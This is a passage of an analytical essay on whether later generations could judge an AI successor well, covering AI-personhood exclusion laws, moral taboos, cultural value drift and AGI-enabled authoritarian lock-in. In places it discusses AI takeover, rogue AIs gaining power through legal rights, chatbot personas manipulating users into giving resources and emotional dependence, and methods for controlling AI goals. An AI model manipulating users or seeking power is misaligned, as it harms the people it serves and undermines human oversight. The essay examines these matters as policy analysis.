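The bills are also less independent than a count of twelve states implies. Those in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri repeat Utah's eleven categories and its definitions. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found ample evidence of coordination across states, almost no organized opposition and little input from experts on consciousness. The shared template makes the bills weaker evidence of a settled norm than if twelve legislatures had each studied the question and reached the same answer, although a text that spreads so easily could reach many more states.

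### What the laws block

Exclusion laws mainly constrain judges. American courts can develop the law case by case, and AI Frontiers expects these statutes to stop judges from deciding on their own that an AI is a person. Utah's prohibition also covers state agencies, local governments and the legislature.

Courts in New York, Oregon and Connecticut have told animal advocates that personhood is a question for legislatures. The legislatures of Idaho and Utah have now barred their courts from recognizing nonhuman persons, so advocates there have to persuade the same bodies that passed the bans. Liebman, who listened to the debates, doubts that legislators considered the idea carefully. In a brief against Utah's law, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), an animal-rights group, argued that one legislature may not "forever bar" courts and later legislatures from recognizing nonhuman persons. The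 trial court dismissed the suit in May 2025, ruling that it could not decide the dispute.

The enacted laws against recognising machine minds are all ordinary statutes, which a later legislature can generally repeal by an ordinary majority, even if they purport to bind it. A constitutional clause would be much harder to remove.

Exclusion laws obstruct an open, deliberate handover to AI, but not an unannounced one. Bentham's Bulldog expected any handover to include a moment when somebody grants AIs control over the legal system, and an exclusion law forbids even a small version of that grant. But it doesn't stop a governor from following an AI's advice on every bill. AI Frontiers notes that these laws also don't address whether something that is not a person can run a corporation.

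Declaring by law that AI cannot be conscious does a different kind of damage. Scott Alexander listed consciousness among the things he would want in a successor, and a state with such a law has told its officials not to look for it. Scientists elsewhere can still look, so the damage depends on whether the law changes what researchers do.

### Whether a law can quiet a field

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026), Tony Rost, who directs an organization called The Harder Problem, reviewed bills and laws on AI consciousness from nine states. None had a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless legislators renewed it, and none provided for scientific review or distinguished today's AI systems from future ones. Rost does not think current systems are strong candidates for consciousness. He objects that a law that is wrong about AI consciousness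 would read the same as one that is right, with no way to correct a mistake in either. In one survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

Rost's precedent for the silencing effect is the Dickey Amendment. In 1996 Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control to use certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". Research on gun violence remained legal, but officials avoided funding it without anyone having to enforce the ban. Funding fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years.

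As Rost acknowledges, the AI bills do not affect research funding. Congress, by contrast, had direct control over the agency and also took away the $2.6 million that the agency had been spending on gun research. No state legislature has similar control over research on machine minds, which companies, foundations and universities in many countries pay for.

The field has also grown since Idaho acted. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published work on structures inside its model that resemble emotions and influence the model's behavior, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, criticize the attention now given to AI's own fate, including Anthropic's decision to ban abusive behavior toward its models. If there is a chilling effect on research, it has not reached the leading companies.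 It would more likely appear at state agencies and public universities in Idaho or Utah.

To keep the question open, Rost proposes a ten-year sunset clause, or at least a requirement that the legislature review the ban if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Rost also points to Britain, where a standing committee advises Parliament on animal sentience as the evidence develops.

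Naaman and Pasquale give a reason to doubt the trigger. They argue that tests can measure an AI's abilities with increasing sophistication, but that no test can establish, without further interpretation, that what it measures is consciousness. If they are right, an expert panel might wait indefinitely for a finding that science cannot provide, or might issue one that opponents dismiss as philosophy. A sunset clause avoids this problem because it requires a vote on a set date, whatever the panel has found. But legislators can still renew a law every ten years with hardly any thought.

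### The case for exclusion

Some defenders of exclusion argue for it more carefully than most of its legislative sponsors do. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Aguirre is the physicist who stated the premise plainly.

Hoel and Aguirre consider two kinds of personhood. Humans have natural personhood, which comes with rights that no government may revoke. Hoel and Aguirre think this kind rests on the consciousness of a unified subject that lasts over time and can have strongly good and bad experiences. They leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness but think the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely. They argue that even if today's systems were conscious, these systems would lack the right kind of consciousness, partly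 because a frontier system resembles a swarm more than a single continuing self.

Corporations have juristic personhood, a practical device that lets them own property and make contracts. Machine corporations are a worry because an AI in charge of a company would in effect hold all the person-like rights that American companies have acquired over the centuries, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) reports that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely on its own, and that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June 2026.

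From there, Hoel and Aguirre expect a slippery slope, because almost any right could give AIs the means to win the next one. They argue that people sympathize with AIs far more readily than with companies, and that AIs can plead their own case. In a summary of the paper, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), Hoel adds that rights are in essence freedom from control, so granting them means losing control. AIs can also be copied, so if they could vote, they would soon outnumber human voters.

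The point about copying seems decisive against giving AIs votes, but much weaker against narrower kinds of status, such as an AI's ability to pay damages from its own funds. AI Frontiers accepts that rogue AIs might use legal rights to gain wealth and power, and suggests targeted bans on AI voting or on access to bank accounts and the stock market. It also argues that an AI with property to lose might have a reason to obey the law, though it admits that nobody knows whether this would work.

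Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, dispute the claim that giving AIs rights means losing control of them. The law already lets governments restrict the liberty of people with full human rights, through quarantine, involuntary commitment and pretrial detention. Alexander and Simon argue that American law would likewise permit a compulsory off-switch for an AI with natural personhood, provided that it suspended the system and preserved its state for a later restart. Deleting the system would be much harder to justify. An off-switch would raise little difficulty for AIs with only corporate status, because a state can dissolve a corporation.

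This answers the legal half of the objection, but the slippery slope argument is mostly political. It concerns what happens when millions of people think of the suspended system as a friend. No off-switch helps once AIs could take over if they tried. Alexander and Simon reply that a cooperative AI with rights may be easier to switch off than a hostile one without them, which is plausible but untested.

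Hoel's case for exclusion leaves room in principle to change course, which is what matters most for the premise. It is far more open than Claggett's "forever and always". Hoel thinks it wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because the systems run on silicon, limits the argument to AI "in its current state", and says that rights should stay with humans and their organizations "at least in the short-term".

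There are two practical obstacles. The first is that if almost any right starts an unstoppable slide, humanity cannot try out a small, revocable grant and learn from the result. It would have to go from no recognition to full recognition in one step, based on theory. The second is the recommendation that developers build "qualiaphobic" AI, which *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (Hoel, 2026) explains as AI designed to have as little potential for consciousness as possible. This would let people deny rights to machines with a clear conscience, and it fits the wishes of the 69% of AIMS respondents who wanted no sentient AI. But a civilization that followed this advice for a century would have only non-conscious AIs to hand over to. Anyone who shares Alexander's criterion would be right to refuse them, and would have to start building a different kind of AI before a handover became an option.

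### Taboos that fell and one that has held

Before in vitro fertilization (IVF) worked, many people found it monstrous, and critics expected it to produce damaged children. Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe in 1971, and they continued with private money. In the United States, a 1975 rule required an ethics board to approve any federally funded IVF research. From 1980 no such board existed, so in practice the government funded none until Congress dropped the rule in 1993. By then the taboo was nearly gone. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, had been born healthy in 1978, clinics funded by patients' fees had spread, and infertile couples had become an obvious constituency. More than ten million children have now been born through IVF.

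After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, human reproductive cloning seemed to be next. Britain and many other countries banned it, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, but the United States never passed a federal ban. A Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so primates can evidently be cloned. Still, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

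IVF and human cloning provoked similar objections at first, about playing God and manufacturing children. But many people badly wanted IVF and had no good alternative, and its first public result was a healthy baby. Few people need cloning, since IVF and donated eggs or sperm already help most of those who might want it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and anyone who tried the same with humans would expect miscarriages and sick children. Cloning can't produce a reassuring first case unless someone runs the experiment that people object to.

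Gun research falls between the two cases. It had researchers and an obvious public purpose, but it depended on a funder that was afraid of Congress. It recovered after further mass shootings and years of pressure from doctors, and Congress again set aside money for it in the 2020 budget. By then Jay Dickey, the congressman the amendment was named after, had publicly changed his mind and called for more research.

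Recognition of machine minds looks more like IVF. It would have beneficiaries who can be seen and heard, including people attached to AI companions, companies that want AI agents to sign contracts, and perhaps the AIs themselves. One jurisdiction can try it while others refuse. A Delaware company that an AI had run well for ten years would be a reassuring first case. Opponents of AI personhood seem to expect support for recognition to grow. Hoel and Aguirre call the present situation unstable and think pressure for AI rights will inevitably increase. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, likewise sees social and legal trends pointing toward some form of recognition, for instance by analogy with existing corporate law.

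Like human cloning, handing the future to AI can't be tried first to see whether it turns out well, at least if the handover is hard to undo. So the taboo against calling an AI a person could collapse within a few decades while the taboo against giving AIs final authority survives much longer. Letting AIs run a company or a city's budget might weaken the taboo against final authority, as long as people could take the power back.

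Three cases are too few to estimate how often taboos end, and two of them were chosen because the taboo fell. The cloning taboo has also lasted less than thirty years, which is very short on the timescale that matters here. The cases do show how a taboo can end while the law still disfavors the tabooed work. The work continued somewhere, and someone with a good reason to want it could say so in public.

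### Repeal and protection

Defenders of the premise can reply that legislatures repeal laws and taboos fade. For statutes, this reply is strong. Gun researchers waited 24 years and IVF researchers in America about 18, and a closure of that length only delays a civilization if the option eventually reopens. The exclusion laws also cover only a few states in one country. For an exclusion law to become permanent, something would have to keep each new generation from reconsidering it, such as a government that nobody can remove.

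It is harder to be confident about taboos, because someone has to propose repeal. A law against machine personhood can remain in force for a century if proposing its repeal is merely embarrassing. This could be more likely with AI than it was with IVF or guns, because companies decide what their AIs say about themselves. If every AI insisted that it had no mind, the people best placed to reopen the question would lose their most persuasive testimony. Hoel instead expects AIs to join the push for their own personhood. Either way, what AIs say would reflect how developers trained them, so it would be weak evidence about whether they are conscious.

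The more ambitious reply is that a taboo protects the later choice by preventing a handover before anyone knows which AIs deserve one. Nichols defended her law this way in Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*. "Once the monster becomes the master," she said, "it is very difficult to switch that back." Aguirre makes the same argument for caution at greater length. Someone who thinks that today's AIs would probably be bad successors should want strong resistance to handing them power, and a norm that people feel instinctively may resist commercial pressure better than a policy paper does.

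The reply works for limits on AIs' power. A rule that AIs may not vote, hold office or control a company without a responsible human lets people keep authority they can still use, and it doesn't require any claim about what AIs are. A government can keep such a rule while funding research on machine consciousness. Declaring that no AI can be conscious does nothing to prevent a premature handover, since an AI does not need to be conscious to take control. It only makes it harder for people to recognise a good successor. Most current bills combine limits on power with declarations about consciousness, and *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that their categories follow little consistent principle. The states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people, a status that some defend by appealing to what an embryo could become.

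A ban on recognising machine minds, though meant to keep the choice in human hands, could also make AIs more likely to take it away. Alexander and Simon warn that conflict and social breakdown can follow when a being's legal status falls far short of what it and many humans think it should be. AIs capable of taking over might be more willing to use force if the law gave them no legitimate way to press a claim. The evidence comes from the treatment of human groups and may not carry over to machines.

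## Changes in human values over generations

If no law or taboo prevents it, a civilization two centuries from now could decide whether to hand the future to AI. The people deciding will have grown up with different schools, religions and machines from anyone alive today, and they will probably care about different things. If Europeans in 1700 had left the questions of slavery, religious toleration and women's rights to Europeans in 2000, they would have received answers that hardly anyone in 1700 would have given. Most people now think those answers were improvements, but they are judging by the values of their own time.

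### Telling drift from learning

Value drift, unlike learning, does not come from better reasons or evidence. Suppose the civilization of 2200 turns down an AI that many people had hoped would be a good successor. Its scientists may have found that the AI has no experiences, so a future full of such AIs would contain nobody to enjoy it. Or people may have come to value human rule for its own sake, so nobody checked whether the AI has experiences. The refusal alone does not show whether the civilization learned something or its values drifted.

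Asking the people of 2200 whether their values are an improvement would not help much. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that almost everyone, whatever their values, is glad that nobody steered history toward different ones. This would be true even of a population devoted to maximizing suffering. Carlsmith would rather ask whether earlier people would approve of the later values if they could think the matter through. On one traditional view, someone could convince Aristotle by explaining why no one is by nature another person's property. If so, abolition was learning by Aristotle's own standards, and he would have made a mistake if he had prevented it.

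Nobody can run this test on Aristotle, and its result would also depend on what counts as thinking a matter through, which people with different values may dispute. But there are indirect signs of whether a change in values came from learning. People who have dropped a view have probably learned something if they can still state the best case for it and say where it fails. If they merely find the old view unthinkable, they may just have adopted the opinions of those around them. Learning is also more likely when societies with little contact reach the same conclusion, and less likely when opinion shifts just as some powerful group begins to profit from the shift. All these signs can mislead, since a true belief may also be profitable, for example.

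A person judging by today's values has a further reason not to count every disagreement with later generations as a loss. Waiting is worth something only because later people may know more, and people who know more will sometimes disagree. Suppose an AI successor has a 40% chance of being good, and there is an even chance that the later generation has drifted so far that it would refuse any successor. If it has not drifted, it judges correctly nine times in ten. A refusal should then raise the estimated chance of drift from 50% to 63% and lower the chance that the successor was good from 40% to 28%, which makes it evidence against both the judges and the AI.

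### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that reasons have much to do with how values change. Cultures change because people copy each other, and in the past, cultures whose customs served them badly tended to disappear. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that this process keeps cultures adaptive, meaning able to sustain and reproduce themselves, only if there are many separate cultures, poorly adapted ones fail often, and neither the surroundings nor the norms change too fast.

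In Hanson's account, the world of three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. War, famine and disease regularly destroyed some of them, and neighbors moved in. The human population doubled only about once in a thousand years. Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, elites everywhere share roughly one culture, and cultures hardly ever die. People also treat activists who change norms as heroes, whether or not the changes help a society last. Some of the resulting drift in values is random, and some, he suspects, is a return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less religion, war and self-control.

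He does not think all cultural change has gone wrong. *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* gives the example of fishing, where people can see who catches the most and copy them. Copying works badly when results are hard to see, when a trial takes a huge group or a very long time, or when everyone punishes those who deviate. Succession has the first two problems to an extreme degree. No civilization has successfully handed its future to AI, so there is no example to copy, and a trial would take a whole civilization and perhaps centuries.

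In Hanson's view, the birth rate is the main selection pressure left. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, while insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who have been doubling every twenty years, come to dominate within a few centuries. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish would number about 13 billion after three centuries. This assumes that most of their children keep staying in the community and having large families, which is a lot to assume for that long. Hanson expects such groups to become rich and peaceful once they dominate, and then to start drifting too.

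A commenter on *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* objected that falling birth rates are strange evidence for cultural drift. The decline seems to have mainly economic causes, such as women's higher wages and the lower economic value of children, and imitation of the West did not cause it in Japan. Norms that lower fertility should also be the harmful norms least likely to last, because the next generation consists disproportionately of the children of people who ignored them.

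Hanson's argument has a bigger problem when applied to succession. He measures success by whether a way of life lasts, and a culture can last without judging well. A culture with eight children per family and a ban on studying machine minds might do very well by his standard and still be very bad at recognizing a good successor. Hanson replies to people who don't care about adaptiveness that lineages without it die out and can then achieve nothing else. That is true, but it shows only that a culture must last to achieve its other goals.

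Bentham's Bulldog expects that, over long periods, the values that persist will be those that spread most efficiently, and that these will resemble neither present values nor the correct ones, if there are correct ones. A value can spread this way without raising birth rates, since people without children have more time to persuade other people's children. Hanson thinks selection has become too weak to keep culture healthy, while Bentham's Bulldog fears it will be strong enough to ruin it. They agree that neither process favors a value because there are good reasons for it.

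Hanson uses this to argue that people worry too selectively about AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon hold values very unlike ours, with or without AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) replies similarly to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful. He thinks their argument is too broad, because it would also apply to any descendants whom selection or training had changed.

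If cultural change sped up fiftyfold, two centuries of waiting would bring as much of it as ten thousand years at the current rate, and it would be odd to call the people at the end "us". But a civilization that held AI back in order to wait would presumably develop more slowly than that.

It also matters whether any human values remain stable. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz recounts a speaker named Katja suggesting to Hanson that instrumental values change a lot, while core ones, such as wanting to experience happiness, have changed much less. She thought biology might limit changes in human values in a way that nothing limits changes in AI values. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be. Both could be partly right. Nearly all people dislike pain and love some other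 people, but this does not settle whether they would give up power to a machine.

Hanson is fairly relaxed about where this leads. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he urges people to let their artificial descendants choose what they become. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, compares giving AIs some control of the future to giving it to children who don't share one's exact values. Carlsmith thinks Hanson's premises support the opposite conclusion. He argues that if our descendants' values would horrify us even after full reflection, anyone who cares how the future goes has a reason to influence those values more. This conclusion makes him uneasy because it could justify a great deal of control over people not yet born, but he distinguishes such influence from locking in today's opinions. He also suspects that Hanson overestimates how much the present would horrify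 the ancient Greeks once someone had explained it to them.

### Abolition and accident

William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that moral change is often contingent, meaning it could easily have gone differently. If it mostly followed reasons or economics, later generations would tend to reach the same verdict whatever happened along the way. His main example is the abolition of slavery, which had been an ordinary institution in most farming civilizations for thousands of years. The campaign that ended it owed a great deal to a small religious group, the Quakers, and to a few stubborn individuals such as Benjamin Lay. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and Britain then pressed other countries to follow. MacAskill thinks that without this movement, slavery might well have survived into a world as technologically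 advanced as ours.

The historian Eric Williams had argued instead in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when industrial capitalism no longer needed the sugar colonies. That would make abolition much closer to inevitable and the moral campaign a minor cause. Later historians, most notably Seymour Drescher, replied that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament ended it. The Dutch also fit Williams's account poorly. They had one of the richest commercial economies in Europe but hardly any popular movement against slavery, and they kept it in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

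Another objection to the emphasis on Quakers and Parliament is that enslaved people fought for their own freedom. The uprising that began in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1791 forced French officials to proclaim emancipation there in 1793, fourteen years before Britain banned the slave trade. If slavery kept provoking revolts on that scale, the pressure against it came from several sources, and it was less likely to survive than an account centered on Quakers suggests. We can't say how much less likely, because we have only one history to observe.

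Even if abolition was contingent, as MacAskill argues, that does not make it drift. The argument against slavery may have been sound all along, while who heard it and when depended on chance. Likewise, two civilizations with equal intelligence and the same evidence might reach opposite verdicts on succession because a few determined people in one of them took up the question at the right moment. Such differences can last a long time. For centuries, vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China, despite a similar climate and similar crops. This is less alarming than Hanson's picture for someone counting on later generations to judge well, but it means that whether those generations accept a sound argument may depend on luck as well as time.

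### Lock-in, drift, or reasons

Bentham's Bulldog defends handing the future to AI against the common worry that AI successors' values would become alien to ours. The argument is that over very long periods, values either stay roughly the same or change. Keeping them the same would require a lock-in, a state of the world very likely to persist for an extremely long time once reached, which Bentham's Bulldog finds terrifying. It would be as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed their values on every later society. If values do change, they will end up alien whether humans or AIs are in charge, so drift is no special objection to putting AIs in charge.

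This defeats the simplest version of the worry, which compares AI values with today's human values. It is less effective against someone who thinks AI values might change further or faster than human ones, or with fewer chances to notice a mistake, because the fact that both would change is no reason to be indifferent between them. The dilemma also concerns the extremely long run, and Bentham's Bulldog talks of preserving values over millions of years. The premise requires only that people judge well when they choose. If they choose within a century or two, what humans would have valued a million years later hardly matters to the choice.

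A third possibility is that values change because people find better reasons. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this possibility, since the proposal is to hand over to AIs whose values change through moral reflection. The disagreement is about whether humans could do this themselves, with AIs as advisers. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they would do it much worse, and that giving humans a veto over wiser AIs would be like giving a complete amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People have also tended to make the moral corrections they minded least, so the remaining errors are probably the ones they will resist correcting most.

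Research on reasoning gives this some support. In an interview published by Stanford CIS, the psychologist Hugo Mercier says that people who start with a wrong intuition rarely improve by reasoning about it, because they mostly look for arguments for what they already believe. Hanson adds that culture came before reason in human evolution and probably left reason in charge only of matters it could judge well, which would exclude basic norms. In *Our Rationality Future*, he describes how elites set out around 1900 to remake culture by abstract reason. He complains that they built on strong moral intuitions and were largely uninterested in where those intuitions came from. He sees three ways forward: rely on reason much less, commit fully to using it to choose adaptive norms, or do nothing and let civilization decline. He thinks decline is by far the most likely.

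The Crooked Timber post *Skepticism and human reason* (2023) suggests that people may reason well together even if they reason badly alone. Someone who misses the holes in their own argument can be very good at finding them in an opponent's. This works best where one side can eventually show the other that it was wrong, which is common in mathematics and rare in ethics. But the abolition of slavery seems to be at least one case where argument helped to overturn an institution that powerful people badly wanted to keep, so the resistance Bentham's Bulldog describes can sometimes be overcome.

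The comparison with Carlsen also assumes that the adviser has better judgment, which is in dispute. Carlsen has won a great many chess games that anyone can check, but there is no similar record for moral advice. A human veto would therefore protect people against an adviser that is worse than it looks, though they would also reject some good advice. Bentham's Bulldog grants that human decision-making has improved dramatically over time, and mainly doubts that it will improve enough before the future is settled, which is less of a concern if humanity can wait.

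So the dilemma leaves out a possible but risky option. People could use it without getting all their values right. Their religion, family life and taste could drift, and they could still judge one question on its merits if they kept the habit of arguing about it and the freedom to do so. The long reflection, a proposed period of safety in which humanity would think before doing anything irreversible, is meant to create these conditions deliberately.

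### How drift could favor a bad handover

Drift could also make people hand over too readily. In the earlier example, perfect judges would get 0.7, a generation that refused every successor would get 0.5, and one that accepted the first successor would get 0.4. Refusing every successor gives the same result as having no option to hand over, so the generation that accepted the first would be worse off than if it had never had the option. If successors are more likely to be good than bad, accepting the first is better than refusing them all.

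Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, describes how people might come to accept a bad successor in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Memetics studies how ideas spread, mutate and compete, whether or not they are true. Kulveit argues that ideas spread more easily when they relieve tension between beliefs. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to see themselves as good. More widely, people dread becoming obsolete, but a few centuries of experience have taught them that progress is usually good for them. The belief that AI ought to replace humanity relieves both tensions by presenting the builders as heroes and the outcome as a happy one.

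He thinks the ideas that could lead to this outcome are already circulating. They include contempt for humans as violent apes, the belief that preferring one's own species is a kind of bigotry, the image of AIs as our children, and claims that the outcome is inevitable. AIs can now spread these ideas too. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious and form bonds with users may spread because people protect them, although the companies that build the models discourage this and often have them deny being conscious.

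Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but some replies to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* complained that he was using an explanation of why people believe it as a rebuttal. One reader noted that a similar explanation would fit people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret. Another wondered whether being nearly certain of doom might itself be comfortable, since further bad news can't hurt much and personal failure hardly matters. Others said that many successionists never felt the dread his explanation attributes to them, and that explaining people's motives cannot settle whether humans are the best long-term stewards of the world.

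In reply, Kulveit agreed that beliefs about AI risk are also a strange and interesting case, and said he did not think most ideas spread by relieving tension. He singled out successionism because it does not help anyone predict events or cooperate, so its spread needs some explanation. He rejects the explanation that it spreads because it is true, because close to no philosophers endorse the versions he has in mind, and questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any answer. That last point seems right, and it also applies to reasons for keeping humans in charge. The memetic account is a good reason for people to check their own motives, but the arguments still need to be checked.

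Kulveit also endorses a version of the premise. He suggests, as one idea against successionism, that humanity could first become much wiser, individually and collectively, and then perhaps decide after reflection to hand the future to AI. One reader thought even this conceded too much. Neither of them mentions that this idea is in tension with the pressures Kulveit describes, which would continue while humanity waited. Those pressures might well grow, because AIs will get better at making their case and more people will depend on AIs.

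Kulveit develops this idea in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The prophecy then died out, along with much of the community that had believed it. Kulveit argues that ideas have always needed living humans to carry them, which limits how deadly a lasting idea can be, and that this limit weakens once ideas can spread from AI to AI. A harmless early example came in 2024, when Google's AI recommended glue on pizza based on an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AIs were soon citing the article. Kulveit expects that a culture shaped this way would make giving the future to AI feel like moral progress.

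A commenter objected that this proves too much. Most ideas have never needed Xhosa people to spread them, yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. There is no particular reason to expect an idea to harm a group just because it doesn't depend on that group. This seems a fair reply to the worry about extinction, but less so to Kulveit's main concern, which is ideas that persuade people to pour resources into spreading them.

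Opinion could equally harden against AIs. Another reader of Kulveit's first essay pointed to people who half-jokingly direct racist language at "clankers". This attitude does not depend on believing that machines are stupid or unconscious, so it could persist even if machines became intelligent and conscious. A generation that grew up with it might refuse a good successor without considering whether it was good.

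### AI's influence on opinion

AI already affects what some people think about AI. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model, have persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and argue for AI rights. He expects later systems to be better at manipulation, whether or not they are wiser about ethics. One reader replied that the faults in today's models need not get worse as models become more capable, and that people could engineer more capable models without them.

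Attachment to one chatbot is weak evidence of how values will change over generations. It is much shallower than a conviction about who should govern the world, and it may not outlast the chatbot. Values over generations depend on what children absorb from parents, friends, schools and perhaps AI companions, and all of these influences could shift together.

A change of opinion also doesn't count as drift just because an AI caused it. Some of the users who came to support AI rights may have heard a good argument for the first time. But Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. This is a danger for a later decision about succession, because an AI skilled enough to explain why it deserves power may also be able to convince people that it does when it doesn't.

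## Authoritarian rule that cannot be removed

The public's values affect the later choice only if the public has some say in it. A government that nobody can remove could make that choice for everyone else while humans remained in charge. No government has yet stayed in power forever, so it helps to know why past ones fell.

### Why past regimes ended

In Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan wondered whether totalitarianism ended so quickly only by luck, and whether future totalitarians could learn to avoid the same end. He answered in full in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The chapter mainly credits foreign armies and changes of leader, and popular revolt plays little part. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, where Hitler faced no serious opposition once he was dictator. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and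 their systems softened because later leaders wanted something different. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave laborers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatized Chinese farming. Gorbachev came to power in 1985, when the party was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and his moderate reforms led to much larger changes.

Caplan argues that these systems ended because of the problem of succession (one human ruler following another), not because they worked badly. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The choice of an heir was the weak point because high officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith. A regime can shut out the world to keep its future leaders loyal, as North Korea does, but then it falls behind its neighbors, who may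 eventually be able to remove it at little risk.

This dilemma disappears if no free countries are left. Caplan therefore fears world government most, and after that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*. He worries less about better surveillance, because it catches dissidents rather than the quiet doubters high up in the party who end such regimes. He worries more about technology that could find or prevent those doubters, such as brain scans and genetic screening, and about life extension. He thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if they could have stayed in peak condition forever.

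Caplan puts the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more at 5%. He also gives four conditional estimates:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
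| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's numbers don't fit the rest of his chapter very well. If a single world state carries a 25% risk, an overall risk of 5% implies at most a 20% chance of one. But he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. He may mean a loose union whose members still count as independent. Otherwise 5% is too low by his own reasoning. He admits to much guesswork, and says that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc basically counts as one data point.

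The estimate is also too narrow for the premise, because an ordinary dictatorship that leaves people alone in most matters can still forbid a handover. Caplan notes that such regimes have been much more durable than totalitarian ones. It is also unclear whether isolated regimes always lose in the end. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice and now has nuclear weapons, so its neighbors could not remove the regime without considerable risk. Caplan hardly considers AI. In a footnote, he doubts that whoever first made a breakthrough in it could keep a monopoly long enough to reorder world politics.

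### How AI could keep a regime in place

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, an institution could pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so it doesn't have to be any smarter than that. They also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

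To make itself impossible to remove, an authoritarian regime would first have to store its goals without loss. A founder's wishes usually fade because later people have only a text to go on, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology. With AGI, a founder could leave behind a mind to consult, either an emulated human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founder. Keeping several copies would protect that mind against damage. Suppose each copy of a stored digit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong at the next check. A majority vote among three copies is then wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies on several continents would prevent an earthquake at one data center from destroying them all.

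Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials with ambitions of their own to carry out their goals. AIs could replace these people if developers could get AIs to pursue the goals people intend. Nobody can yet do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues think a regime would face an easier version of the problem, because human-level AIs would be enough. The regime could check them slowly and expensively, since a government without rivals can ban faster competitors. The AIs' goals would also only have to be close to the ruler's, since a ruler might prefer an AI that mostly agrees with them to a long line of human heirs. If even this proves too hard, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world, so failure would not restore ordinary human politics.

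An AI that keeps learning might also change what it wants. To prevent this, the regime could start an unaltered copy of the original AI whenever a hard case arose. It could brief several copies separately, giving them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed. It could regularly reset working AIs to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise them. If some argument still changed the AIs' goals, the regime could keep them from seeing it, or even forbid philosophy. Values that would turn out incoherent on reflection can survive if the regime stops people and AIs from reflecting.

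That last measure would most undermine the premise that people would use the waiting time to find out which AIs would make good successors. This regime would stop them from finding out to preserve itself.

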